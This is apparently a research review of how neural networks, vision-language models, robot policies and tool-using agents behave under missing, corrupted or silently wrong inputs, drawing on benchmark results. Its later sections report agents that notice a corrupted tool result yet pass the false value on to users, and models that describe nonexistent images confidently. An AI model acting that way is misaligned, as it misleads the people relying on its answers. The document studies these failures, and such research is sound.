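*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that a neural network's predictions tend to drift towards a single constant as its inputs differ more from the training data. This is more orderly than the confident nonsense that people usually worry about. The experiments used image and text models trained on eight data sets and tested on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as blurred photographs, or sketches of objects that the model had seen only in photographs. The constant was close to the best guess a model could make without seeing its input. For a classifier, that guess is the frequency of each class in the training data, and for a model that minimises squared error, it is the average answer.

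A neural network layer computes *σ*(*Wφ* + *b*), where *φ* is the previous layer's output, *W* holds the weights, *b* holds the biases and *σ* is a nonlinear function. Training tunes *W* to a few patterns common in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns poorly, so *Wφ* is small and shrinks further in later layers, until the output depends mostly on the biases. Kang and colleagues measured this shrinkage in image classifiers and found that the biases alone produced an output close to the best constant guess.

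A designer can use this drift to make a system cautious. In one experiment, a model earned 1 point for correctly naming the object in a picture, lost 4 for a wrong answer, and got 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points, so abstaining is the best choice when the picture gives no information. A network trained to predict the points for each option abstained more often as the pictures became noisier. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining is never the correct label and so is never part of the constant guess it drifts toward. The two models did about equally well on normal pictures, so testing only on those would not have revealed this difference.

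It is not yet known whether control policies drift in the same way. Kang and colleagues leave imitation learning and the main kinds of reinforcement learning to future work. Even if they do, the default may not be safe. An imitation policy trained with squared error would drift towards the average demonstrated action, which for a car is roughly to carry on straight ahead at the usual speed. If the demonstrators passed obstacles on the left half the time and on the right half the time, the average action would steer the car into the obstacle. *XQCfD* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning policies that start from demonstrations, has to use a specially designed network to make the policy choose evenly among all actions in unfamiliar states. Choosing this way helps an agent explore, but it would be a poor response to a broken sensor on a moving vehicle.

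The drift toward a constant output isn't universal either. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that a common type of simple network becomes linear far from its training data, so its output can keep growing as the input does. A sensor stuck at an extreme value could then push the steering or throttle to its limit. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that both results are correct, but for different networks, because layers that normalise their inputs and outputs confined to a fixed range prevent runaway values and favour the constant. It adds that the constant may be more dangerous, since a plausible middling output arouses less suspicion. The success rates for the robot arms with blanked depth don't show which happened there, because an arm fails the task whether it stops or swings wildly.

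A silent fault may not trigger the drift towards the constant at all, because the drift begins only when the network's internal features stop matching familiar patterns, and a corrupted input can match them very well. Kang and colleagues saw this in a model that estimates age from photographs of faces. Blurring the photographs moved its estimates towards the constant, as expected, but speckled noise moved them away from it, towards older ages, possibly because the model had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A frozen or zeroed sensor is an even harder case, because its value may lie well within the healthy range while every other input is normal.

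In the walking-robot experiments, Ziegler and colleagues tried a simple detector that measured the share of sensor readings that were unusual for that point in the robot's stride. They set its threshold just high enough to avoid false alarms in fault-free calibration runs. The detector never went off in any of the 640 faulty episodes, even when the fault was disabling. A single bad sensor among dozens had little effect on the overall share of unusual readings.

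Some agents compute a more sensitive measure of how unusual their inputs are. In the driving agents that Zollicoffer and colleagues studied, the gap between the world model's predictions and the observations grew steadily as the researchers added noise. But the standard version of the agent does not use that gap to choose actions, and its driving generally got worse as more sensors failed.

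## What do vision-language and robot models do when the image is missing or degraded?

A vision-language model reads images and text and writes text. If the image fails to load, the model still receives the question, which often contains enough to suggest an answer. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models what type of fracture was visible in a chest X-ray, but did not attach an image. The question implies that an X-ray exists and shows a fracture, and a model trained on medical text can name a common type.

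Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace this habit to the training objective, which rewards a model for giving the correct answer a high probability. Let *Q* be the question, *V* the image and *A* the answer. The best model that ignores the image does worse than the best model that reads it by only

*I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*) = *H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*)

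where *H* is the average uncertainty about the answer. Suppose the answer to a yes/no question is "yes" 95% of the time, and the image always settles it. Looking at the image then improves the training score by 0.29 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if the two answers were equally common. Training therefore puts little pressure on the model to look. The training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so nothing in training determines how the model responds to one. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that it answers as if it had seen the most likely image for that question.

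Their experiments support this account. When given a blank or wrong image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, treated it as if it supported the question 45% of the time. Further training on ordinary questions with the right images raised the rate to 96%. When that training also included refusals to unanswerable questions about valid images, the rate was 77%. Training the model to decline on blank and wrong images reduced the rate to 6%, but the model then also declined 22% of the questions that came with the right image.

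In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that two processes produce such answers. The model may answer from patterns in the text, or it may build an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answer from that. They could predict from a model's internal activations whether an answer would be the same without the image. This is indirect evidence for the hypothesis, because an answer may also stay the same when the image confirms it.

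### How often models notice that there is no image

Asadi and colleagues asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, 200 questions about images that were not there. On average, the models described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. When the prompts included extra instructions that evaluators commonly add, most models did so 90 to 100% of the time. When the team repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from nonexistent medical images, heart attacks and melanoma were among its most common answers.

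Open models differ widely in how often they refuse to answer when images are missing. *OneScene-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can combine several views of a scene, counted explicit refusals when the images were absent. Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B never refused. Gemma-4-31B's refusal rate varied with the kind of question. It refused 293 of 300 questions about spatial reasoning but only 21 of 700 about counting.

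Larger models do somewhat better. Ahmed and colleagues found that when the image was blank or wrong, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model gave unsupported answers to 45% of questions, and the 72-billion-parameter model to 28%. Their automatic judge overcounted such answers compared with human labels, so the true rates are probably lower.

How an evaluator scores a refusal affects how robust a model seems. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, found that GPT-5-family models sometimes left the answer blank and explained that the figure was missing. If the evaluator marks those blanks as wrong, the model scores lower without images and looks more fragile than a model that guesses.

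### Driving questions with black images

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduces DriveBench, a benchmark that tests 12 vision-language models on questions about road scenes. The questions cover what nearby objects are doing, what they will do next, what the car should do and how it will move. Each model answers with clean images, images corrupted in 15 ways (such as fog, lens obstruction, lost frames and motion blur) and completely black images. The table shows accuracy on the multiple-choice perception questions, where random guessing among three options would score about 33%.

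| Model | Clean images | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

People scored 93.3% with clean images, so the images contained the answers. GPT-4o did as well without the images as with them, probably because the questions name a camera and the object's position in its frame, which hints at how the object is moving. LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" whatever the image showed. The scores below 33% are harder to interpret, because they could reflect refusals as well as wrong answers.

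The models rarely volunteered that an image was damaged. When the prompt mentioned the corruption, some began to answer that they couldn't tell what an object was doing, and GPT-4o's accuracy on images from a crashed camera fell by 13 points. This suggests that the models could recognise damage but ignored it unless prompted. They all date from 2024 or earlier, but Asadi and colleagues found the same underlying habit in much stronger models.

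### Ignoring an input or coping without it

A model can keep its score after losing an input because it copes well with the loss or because it never used the input. Only the first is robustness. DriveBench's scores for predicting the car's own behaviour, in which another model marks answers and explanations out of 100, show how to tell them apart:

| | Clean | Corrupted | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
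| GPT-4o | 45.4 | 44.3 | 50.0 |
| InternVL2 | 54.6 | 40.8 | 20.1 |

GPT-4o scored higher with black images than with clean ones, so its clean score provides no evidence that it used the pictures. Keeping 98% of that score under corruption, compared with 75% for InternVL2, therefore doesn't show that it is more robust. InternVL2 scored 54.6 with clean images and 20.1 with black ones, a difference of 34.5 points. Under corruption it kept 20.7 of those points, or 60%, which is a meaningful measure of robustness. The same calculation for GPT-4o would divide by a negative number. Human scores on these questions fell from 69.5 to 54.1, which confirms that the corruption hid useful information.

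Comparing a model's scores with and without images works only if the run without images is fair. Evaluators often tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored lower under that instruction than when they silently left the image out, so the usual check understates how well a model can do without images. They also trained a small text-only model on a chest X-ray benchmark with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading image model they compared it with, as well as the average radiologist.

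Asadi and colleagues make a test that requires the image by running every candidate model without images and deleting each question that any model answers correctly. A model that gives the same answers with and without the images would score zero on the remaining questions.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1, all questions | GPT-5.1, kept questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% | 67.1% |
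| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% | 15.4% |

GPT-5.1 clearly uses the images in MMMU-Pro. Its 15.4% on the microscopy questions could be mostly luck, since a model's guesses vary from run to run. The filter also tends to remove easy questions, so the drop in score reflects more than blind guessing. Corrupting the images in the filtered test would show how robust a model's vision is, at least where it scores well on the intact images.

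### Robots with moved, blurred and blocked cameras

A vision-language-action model extends this design to control a robot. It takes camera images and a written instruction, and outputs commands for the robot's arm and gripper. Researchers usually test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on these tasks, changing one aspect of the tasks at a time. The table gives success rates for four of the models.

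| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% | 76.5% |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% | 1.1% |
| Image noise and blur | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% | 19.3% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% | 4.4% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% | 25.3% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% | 31.6% |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% | 4.1% |
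| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% | 26.8% |

Newer models do better. A method in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reached 98.3% under changed lighting and 84.0% under noise, but only 69.7% when the camera moved. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that succeeded in 96.8% of standard episodes and 80.0% across all altered episodes.

Fei and colleagues checked whether the models really tolerated lighting changes by replacing camera images with black frames. Success fell to almost zero when every camera was black, so the models depended on vision. When only the fixed scene camera was black, three models still succeeded 43 to 67% of the time by using the camera on the robot's wrist. Much of their tolerance therefore came from the wrist camera, whose view the lighting affected less. Models with only the scene camera did far worse when the lighting changed.

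*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models against 22 disturbances at three strengths. Blocking part of the camera image did the most damage on average, reducing the models to 33% of their normal success rate. The effect of motion blur varied widely between models. As the blur grew stronger, π0.5 (a successor to π0) fell from 67% of its normal success rate to 36% and then 0.5%, while TBD-VLA stayed near 68%. When a loss appears in full at the mildest setting and doesn't grow, part of it may come from the test set-up, so the differences between disturbances are more reliable than the absolute losses.

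Chen and colleagues also removed proprioception, the robot's own reading of its joints and gripper. At the strongest setting, three models kept 7% or less of their normal success, while the other four, including π0.5, did about as well as they did at the mildest. Those four may have coped with the loss, or they may never have used the readings. Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Blackout vs. Freeze* that the version of π0.5 released for LIBERO doesn't take proprioception as an input. If Chen and colleagues tested that version, its steady score doesn't show whether it is robust.

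### Memorised movements

Fei and colleagues tested how OpenVLA-OFT responds to changes in the written instruction. It still performed well when they reworded the instruction, and on one group of tasks it did about as well when they deleted it. But when they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot often still went for the original object. The model handled rewording well because it made little use of the instruction.

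*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that robots made almost the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. In one example, the researchers removed the target bottle, and the arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed on air. Repeating the usual movements works on LIBERO because its test tasks are nearly identical to its training tasks. Success for OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero once the object was more than 0.2 units from its usual position, while π0.5 tolerated about twice that distance.

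However, these models also rely on the current image rather than simply replaying recorded movements. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) hid the target object from π0.5 by painting background over it, and success fell by 76 percentage points on average. Suh and colleagues erased objects from one camera's view at a time while leaving them physically in place. Erasing them from the scene camera reduced success from about 95% to between 36 and 57%, and erasing them from the wrist camera reduced it to 3% or less. One explanation that fits all these results is that the robot uses the familiar scene to recall roughly where to reach, then needs a close view to complete the grasp.

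Shi and colleagues also show that removing an input requires blocking every path it takes through the model. They tested π0.5 on ten tasks that share one scene but have different goals. When they blocked the direct path from the instruction to the part of the model that generates movements, success stayed at 96.5%, because the instruction had already mixed with the image data earlier in the network. When they blocked that mixing too, success fell to 10.5%, about what a robot would score by doing the same task every time. On another group of tasks, where the scene reveals more about the goal, the model still succeeded 70.5% of the time with both paths blocked.

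### Black frames and frozen frames

Suh and colleagues tested two robot models, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T, comparing how they performed when one camera was blacked out or its image was frozen from the start of an episode. The other camera and proprioception still worked. Each success rate comes from 450 simulated episodes.

| Fault | Success across the two models |
|---|---|
| Scene camera black | 28.9% and 51.6% |
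| Wrist camera black | 13.1% and 12.2% |
| Scene camera frozen | 5.8 to 9.3% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0 to 3.6% |

The robots did not stop when the camera image went black or froze. A model that outputs only movements cannot report a lost image, so it needs an added stop rule or a separate failure detector. On the group of tasks where the team measured movement, black frames made the commands 12 to 34% smaller on average. Frozen frames were more dangerous. With a frozen wrist camera, π0.5 knocked other objects out of place in 43% of episodes, compared with 5% with a black one. It also pressed hard on something for a sustained period in 36% of episodes with a frozen camera and in none with a black one. GR00T exceeded a joint's speed limit in 82% of episodes with a frozen wrist camera and 3% with a black one.

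A frozen image is nearly correct at first. For the first 20 steps after the wrist camera froze, the robots' commands pointed in almost the same direction as with a working camera. The two directions were essentially unrelated by steps 50 to 79, by which time the arm had moved but the image still showed it at its starting point.

The ranking reversed when the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed on an object. Black frames then caused more drops than frozen ones, perhaps because the frozen frame still showed the object in the gripper. With a black wrist camera, π0.5 dropped the object in 4% of episodes with proprioception and 29% without it.

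The team repeated the main comparison on a real arm that had to put a block in a bowl, with ten trials per condition. π0.5 succeeded in all ten trials with working cameras, nine with the scene camera black, five with it frozen, and none with the wrist camera either black or frozen. In two of the nine successes with the scene camera black, the robot also hit something it was not supposed to touch.

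## Do language-model agents notice a plausible but wrong tool result?

Unlike a robot policy, which outputs only movements, a language-model agent can write that a result looks wrong. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) tested whether models do this when a calculator is broken. They gave five models 300 arithmetic problems, such as (2 + 3) × 5, along with the calculator's output. The output had a wrong digit (21 instead of 25), the wrong size (205) or the wrong sign (−25), and the basic prompt contained no hint of a fault.

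GPT-3.5 solved up to 85% of the problems without a calculator but only 23% with the broken one, because it tended to copy the wrong answer and invent a justification for it. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 90% to 76%. The team then added two sentences to the prompt, warning that the tool could be wrong and asking the model to verify its output. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when it reasoned step by step, and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%.

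The models did better when they only had to accept or reject the calculator's output. Without any warning, GPT-3.5 judged 79% of outputs correctly in a set where half were correct. It could therefore recognise many errors that it would otherwise have copied. In this task, warnings made the smaller models reject many correct outputs.

Newer models still sometimes miss wrong tool results. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 a set of 31 mathematics problems and corrupted at most one tool result in each. Both models got every graded problem right when the tools worked. With a corrupted result, Haiku got 21 of 29 right and Sonnet got 22 of 27. The problems were easy enough to solve mentally, so the models could have caught these errors without another source.

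In data analysis, the source table often contains the evidence that a result is wrong. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) altered what the tools returned, for instance by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong store, but left the tables intact. The tables for numerical tasks had only 4 to 12 rows. On 34 numerical tasks, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate fell from 100% to 32% in one agent framework and from 97% to 62% in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 100% to 68% and from 97% to 85% in the same frameworks. The results may differ between frameworks partly because some agents call the affected tools less often.

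### A wrong value in the middle of a task

These scores combine noticing an error with correcting it. Kraishan measured the two separately on 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with simulated file systems, trading accounts, travel bookings and vehicles. In each task, a user makes several requests in turn. Kraishan tested six models, one reasoning model and one instruct model from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Unlike the instruct models, the reasoning models work through a problem at length before acting.

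Every model ran every task twice in each of five conditions, one without faults and four that each had a different fault. This gave 1,440 trials. Another 480 trials tested an extra instruction on the two Claude models, for a total of 1,920. The table shows how often agents treated the tool result as a problem.

| Condition | Treated as a problem |
|---|---|
| No fault, call succeeded | 26.8% |
| Timeout (loud) | 91.6% |
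| Tool no longer available (loud) | 91.2% |
| Parameter renamed (loud) | 91.2% |
| Wrong value returned (silent) | 58.8% |

Agents noticed the three loud faults almost equally often, 91.3% of the time overall, even though the faults require different responses. All three produce an error message. Agents noticed silent faults about 32 percentage points less often. Timing doesn't explain this gap, since timeouts and wrong values both occurred at a median of step 2. The size of the gap is less certain, because with only 24 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the rate at which agents noticed silent faults runs from 46% to 71%.

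The first row of the table shows that agents complained in 26.8% of trials when nothing was wrong. If they did so at the same rate in the faulty trials, regardless of the fault, some of the 58.8% would have been complaints about something else. Correcting for these gives (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8), so the agents would have noticed about 44% of the wrong values. The same calculation gives 88% for the loud faults.

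The baseline also makes an agent's complaints less useful as an alarm. By Bayes' rule, a complaint multiplies the odds of a silent fault by 58.8 / 26.8, or about 2.2. If 1% of tool results are silently wrong, a complaint raises the probability of a fault to only about 2%, and the absence of a complaint lowers it to about 0.6%.

No agent could have caught every wrong value in this experiment. Kraishan gives examples of errors that an agent could catch, such as a fuel level above the tank's capacity or a list that has lost an item since the agent last read it. But the fault often just changes a number, and a share price that is 20% too high may still look plausible. Many of the faults also occurred at the first or second step, when the agent had seen little that could contradict them.

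Kraishan first asked the judge model that scores detection to distinguish agents that acknowledged a problem from those that noticed an anomaly and explained it away. The judge and a human coder disagreed too often on this, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Merging the labels into a yes-or-no question raised kappa to 0.69, but it means the study can't show how often agents rationalise an error away. An agent that noticed an error but wrote nothing about it also counts as having missed it.

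### Why noticing did little for recovery

Kraishan counts an agent as having recovered if it matched the end state of a fault-free run. Agents recovered in 55.6% of the trials in which they noticed the fault and 55.7% of those in which they didn't. The rates are nearly equal partly because the faults that agents noticed most were not the easiest to fix.

| Condition | Noticed | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
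| Tool no longer available | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Parameter renamed | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Wrong value returned | 58.8% | 60.4% |
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |

An agent almost always notices when a tool is no longer available, but retrying won't restore it. When Kraishan compared trials with the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high if the agent had noticed the fault. When the trials also used the same model, the odds were 1.3 times as high, which could be due to chance. Some of the apparent benefit of noticing may therefore come from better models being better at both noticing faults and recovering from them.

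The 60.4% recovery rate for wrong values is also less reassuring than it looks, because an agent that reads out a wrong account balance leaves the account unchanged, so the trial counts as a recovery. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026), which tested older models on tasks such as booking meetings and flights, has the same weakness. Judged by end state, 97.5% of runs succeeded when tools silently returned partial data and 98.75% when they timed out, a difference of one run out of the 80 for each fault.

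Obvious tool faults can lower task scores more than silent ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, injected five kinds of tool fault into existing benchmarks. Outright execution failures reduced scores the most, while incomplete responses reduced them comparatively little. An agent can't finish a task if it never receives the information it needs, even if it knows the information is missing.

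### Reasoning models noticed less

In Kraishan's trials, the reasoning models noticed fewer faults than the instruct models in all three families, but they changed course more often. The rates below cover loud and silent faults together.

| | Noticed: reasoning / instruct | Replanned: reasoning / instruct | Recovered: reasoning / instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82.0% / 88.2% | 75.2% / 70.8% | 66.5% / 68.3% |
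| DeepSeek | 78.6% / 82.5% | 74.6% / 65.9% | 38.9% / 42.1% |
| Qwen | 67.5% / 84.0% | 92.6% / 74.8% | 44.2% / 46.6% |

Across 450 matched pairs of trials, the reasoning models noticed wrong results 9.3 percentage points less often and replanned 10.4 points more often. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Kraishan suggests that extended reasoning helps a model find another course of action more than it helps the model check a returned value.

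Other explanations are possible. Some of the extra replanning may be agents accepting a wrong value and moving on, which also counts as replanning. A reasoning model may also work out that a value is wrong without saying so in its next message. DeepSeek's reasoning model sometimes wrote tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran. Only the Qwen pair shows a clear difference on its own, and three pairs are too few to establish a general rule about reasoning models.

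Wang and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models are mostly less robust. They describe models that treat noise as a meaningful signal and build elaborate arguments around it. But their comparison mixes different models, and when they tested the same model with reasoning on and off, it was often more robust with reasoning on. On a customer-service benchmark with tool faults, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 68% of its normal score without reasoning and 78% with it. Most of the other models they tested both ways also kept more of their score with reasoning on. Some of these faults were obvious, so the scores don't show whether reasoning helps a model notice a wrong value. The evidence supports only the conclusion that choosing a reasoning model doesn't dependably protect against silent faults.

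### Asking agents to check

In the 480 additional trials, Kraishan added a line asking the agent to briefly check after each tool call whether the result was what it expected. Agents noticed 60.6% of wrong values without the line and 59.6% with it. The line also had no measurable effect on recovery or false alarms.

Differences between the tasks may explain why the warning had a large effect in the calculator test but this line did not. Sun and colleagues' models were shown a single output and told that the tool might be wrong. Kraishan's agents had to spot the error while carrying out a plan, and the line didn't mention that tools could return false values. Their standard prompt already told them to keep working if a tool behaved unexpectedly, so the line may have added little. Kraishan's result covers one instruction and one pair of models.

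A general instruction also lets the model decide when to check. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi compared mandatory and optional checks in their mathematics test. When the harness intercepted every first answer and prompted the model to reconsider it, both models correctly answered every graded problem with a corrupted result. When the model could choose when to call a verification tool, accuracy stayed between 79% and 85%. The models called one such tool in only 7 of 54 corrupted trials and another in 19 of 55.

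The perfect score overstates what reconsidering can achieve. In 11 of the 55 trials with a compulsory review, the model repeated the call and received the correct value, because the fault affected only one call. A review would probably help less if the tool were wrong every time, or if the problem were too hard to solve without the tool.

### Errors that break common sense

In ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues excluded wrong values that are impossible to catch. They instructed a language model to generate silent faults that could each be detected with common sense or basic logic, without outside information. Examples include a negative price, a confirmed booking with no booking number, a list of two items with a stated total of ten, and weather for Tokyo when the agent asked about Beijing. Each fault also had to change values that later tools use.

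The benchmark has 400 tasks, each of which runs once without faults and once in each of four conditions: loud or silent, and transient or permanent. Nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted all 2,000 cases. Zhu and colleagues define the recovery rate as

recovery rate = runs in which the agent handles the fault correctly ÷ runs in which it meets the fault

An agent handles a fault correctly if it retries, switches tools or stops, whichever the fault calls for, even if it doesn't complete the rest of the task. The table gives average recovery rates across the nine models when the prompt warned them about faulty tools. The silent rates are calculated from the loud rates and the reported gaps.

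| | Loud | Silent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient fault | 81.4% | 27.7% | 53.8 points |
| Permanent fault | 38.1% | 17.6% | 20.5 points |

The average gap is 37 points. It is smaller for permanent faults only because agents also handled loud permanent faults badly, so the rate had less room to fall.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows how much the warning changed. It completed 77% of the tasks when no tool failed.

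| Fault | Success: standard prompt → warning | Recovery: standard prompt → warning |
|---|---|---|
| Loud, transient | 49.0% → 75.5% | 59.7% → 90.6% |
| Loud, permanent | 27.0% → 39.5% | 27.7% → 38.9% |
| Silent, transient | 5.8% → 27.8% | 5.1% → 30.0% |
| Silent, permanent | 6.0% → 25.3% | 7.1% → 26.6% |

With the standard prompt, a silent transient fault cut the agent's success rate from 77% to under 6%, even though the errors were meant to be obvious and a single retry would have returned the correct value. Adding a warning raised the success rate about fivefold but left it far below normal.

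Better detection accounts for only part of that improvement. The warning told the agent to consider whether each result was complete and reasonable, but it also said that other combinations of tools might work and that the agent should stop if a step was impossible. Recovery from loud transient faults rose by 31 points, even though those faults already came with an error message.

The benefit also varied greatly between models. The warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success under silent transient faults from 6.8% to 43.3%, whereas MiniMax-M2.7's went from 9.5% to 9.3%. In the calculator test, weaker models tended to gain the most from a warning. ToolMaze requires the model to do much more after it notices an error, which may be why a warning alone didn't help some of the weaker models.

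### Does scale help?

Zhu and colleagues fitted straight lines to six open models' scores against the logarithm of model size. For every tenfold increase in parameters, success on fault-free tasks rose by 17.85 percentage points and the recovery rate by only 4.88. They conclude that recovery from faults does not simply follow from general ability and may need its own training.

The slopes are a weak basis for prediction, because the six models come from several developers and differ in much more than size. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the larger model has about 11 times as many parameters as the smaller, but its fault-free success was only 0.5 points higher in one set of runs and 6.5 points higher in the other. Much of the steep rise in fault-free success therefore seems to reflect differences between model families. The recovery rate in this analysis also combines loud and silent faults, so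 it doesn't show how quickly the ability to notice wrong values improves.

### Comparing the two studies

Kraishan's agents noticed 58.8% of silent faults, while agents in ToolMaze recovered from only 18 to 28%, even though the ToolMaze errors were supposed to be easier to spot. These rates are not directly comparable, because noticing a fault is different from recovering from it.

| | Kraishan | Zhu and colleagues |
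|---|---|---|
| Silent fault | A changed number, missing list item or replaced field | A value that breaks common sense or logic |
| What counts | The agent's words treat the result as a problem | The agent takes the right action |
| False-alarm baseline | 26.8% | None reported |
| Harm from a wrong value | Often limited to what the agent reports | Spreads to later tools |

If an agent remarks on an odd value but uses it anyway, Kraishan counts this as a detection, whereas it is a failure in ToolMaze. In one of Zhu and colleagues' case studies, a model recognised a permanent corruption but still called the next tool. Agents may therefore have noticed more errors than the low recovery rates suggest.

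Dividing the recovery rate for silent faults by the rate for loud ones gives a rough estimate of how often agents notice silent faults, which is 34% for transient faults and 46% for permanent ones. This assumes that agents notice every loud fault and respond as well to the silent faults they notice. The true figures could be higher if agents often notice a wrong value but hesitate to override it. The estimates are close to Kraishan's detection rate, which is 44% after subtracting the baseline. That may be a coincidence, since the models, prompts and errors differ, but both results suggest that agents miss a large share of silent faults.

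Whether an agent notices a bad tool result affects what it tells the user as well as the end state. Kaynar and colleagues trace fabricated answers to agents that accept bad data when they first receive it, without detecting a problem. But noticing alone doesn't protect the user, since *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) found that agents may question a corrupted result in their reasoning and still pass it on.

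## Do agents that suspect a tool result act on the suspicion?

An agent that spots a wrong tool result can discard it, warn the user, or use it anyway. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues fed false tool results to 14 language models and compared the final answers with what the models could do unaided and, where possible, with the reasoning behind those answers.

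The experiments covered three tools. In the search task, agents answered 418 factual questions using web search, and another model rewrote the search results to support a false answer. In the sub-agent task, agents summarised papers and novels by calling a second language model, whose summaries contained a false claim. In the code task, agents solved 300 arithmetic problems by running Python, and the harness multiplied every number in the output by a fixed factor.

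The errors varied in plausibility. For the question of who is chancellor of Germany, the plausible false answer was the former chancellor Olaf Scholz, the unrelated one was "11", and the invented one was "Teslan Fengrave". In the code task, plausible errors changed the size of a number by a factor of up to 2, and large errors by a factor of up to 101. The sign was also reversed in half of the problems in each group.

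### Adoption and override

The adoption rate is the share of runs exposed to the false value in which the agent gives that value as its answer. The override rate is the adoption rate on items that the model answers correctly without a tool in at least two of three attempts.

One question asked which animal was the first to orbit the Earth. All 14 models answer Laika without a tool. The false search results named Albert II, a monkey that reached space in 1949 but never went into orbit. Suppose a model sees these results in three runs and answers Albert II in two of them. Those two adoptions in three runs count towards the model's adoption rate, and also towards its override rate because it answers correctly without a tool. If the model couldn't answer the question unaided, for example because it was about a recent event, they would count only towards the adoption rate.

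The table gives averages across the 14 models for plausible errors.

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

No model resisted false results from all three tools. Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted only 4.9% of the plausible errors in the code task but 67.7% in search. On 90 of the search questions, four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) adopted the false answer in 49 to 59% of the runs in which they saw it. They adopted it for 33 to 40% of the questions they had just answered correctly without a tool.

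Models rejected errors more often when they could check them easily. In the code task, they adopted 13% of the plausible errors in addition problems and 57% of those in logarithms. They adopted 56% of errors that had the right sign and 15% of those with the sign reversed. But agents also adopted some errors that should have been obvious, such as the unrelated search answer "11" to a question about the chancellor. They adopted unrelated answers like this in 12.6% of the runs where they saw them.

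A high override rate doesn't always mean that an agent gave up something it knew. In another test, on multiple-choice questions about long documents, the override rate was 91.9%. But the agents couldn't read the documents, and without a report they answered only 40% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Many of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses, and the false report was the only evidence they had.

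### Signs of suspicion

Nearly every model ran code more often when the output was corrupted than when it was correct, which suggests that many agents noticed something odd. Running more code seldom showed them whether the output was wrong, because it was corrupted by the same factor throughout each problem. An agent could still have exposed the fault by printing a known number, such as 1, and seeing a different one returned.

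The agents' reasoning gives more direct evidence. The table covers runs of the code task in which the agent adopted a plausible error.

| Model | Mentions a conflict | Mentions the correct value |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Think | 96.0% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Think | 87.9% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 13.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4.1% | 0.8% |

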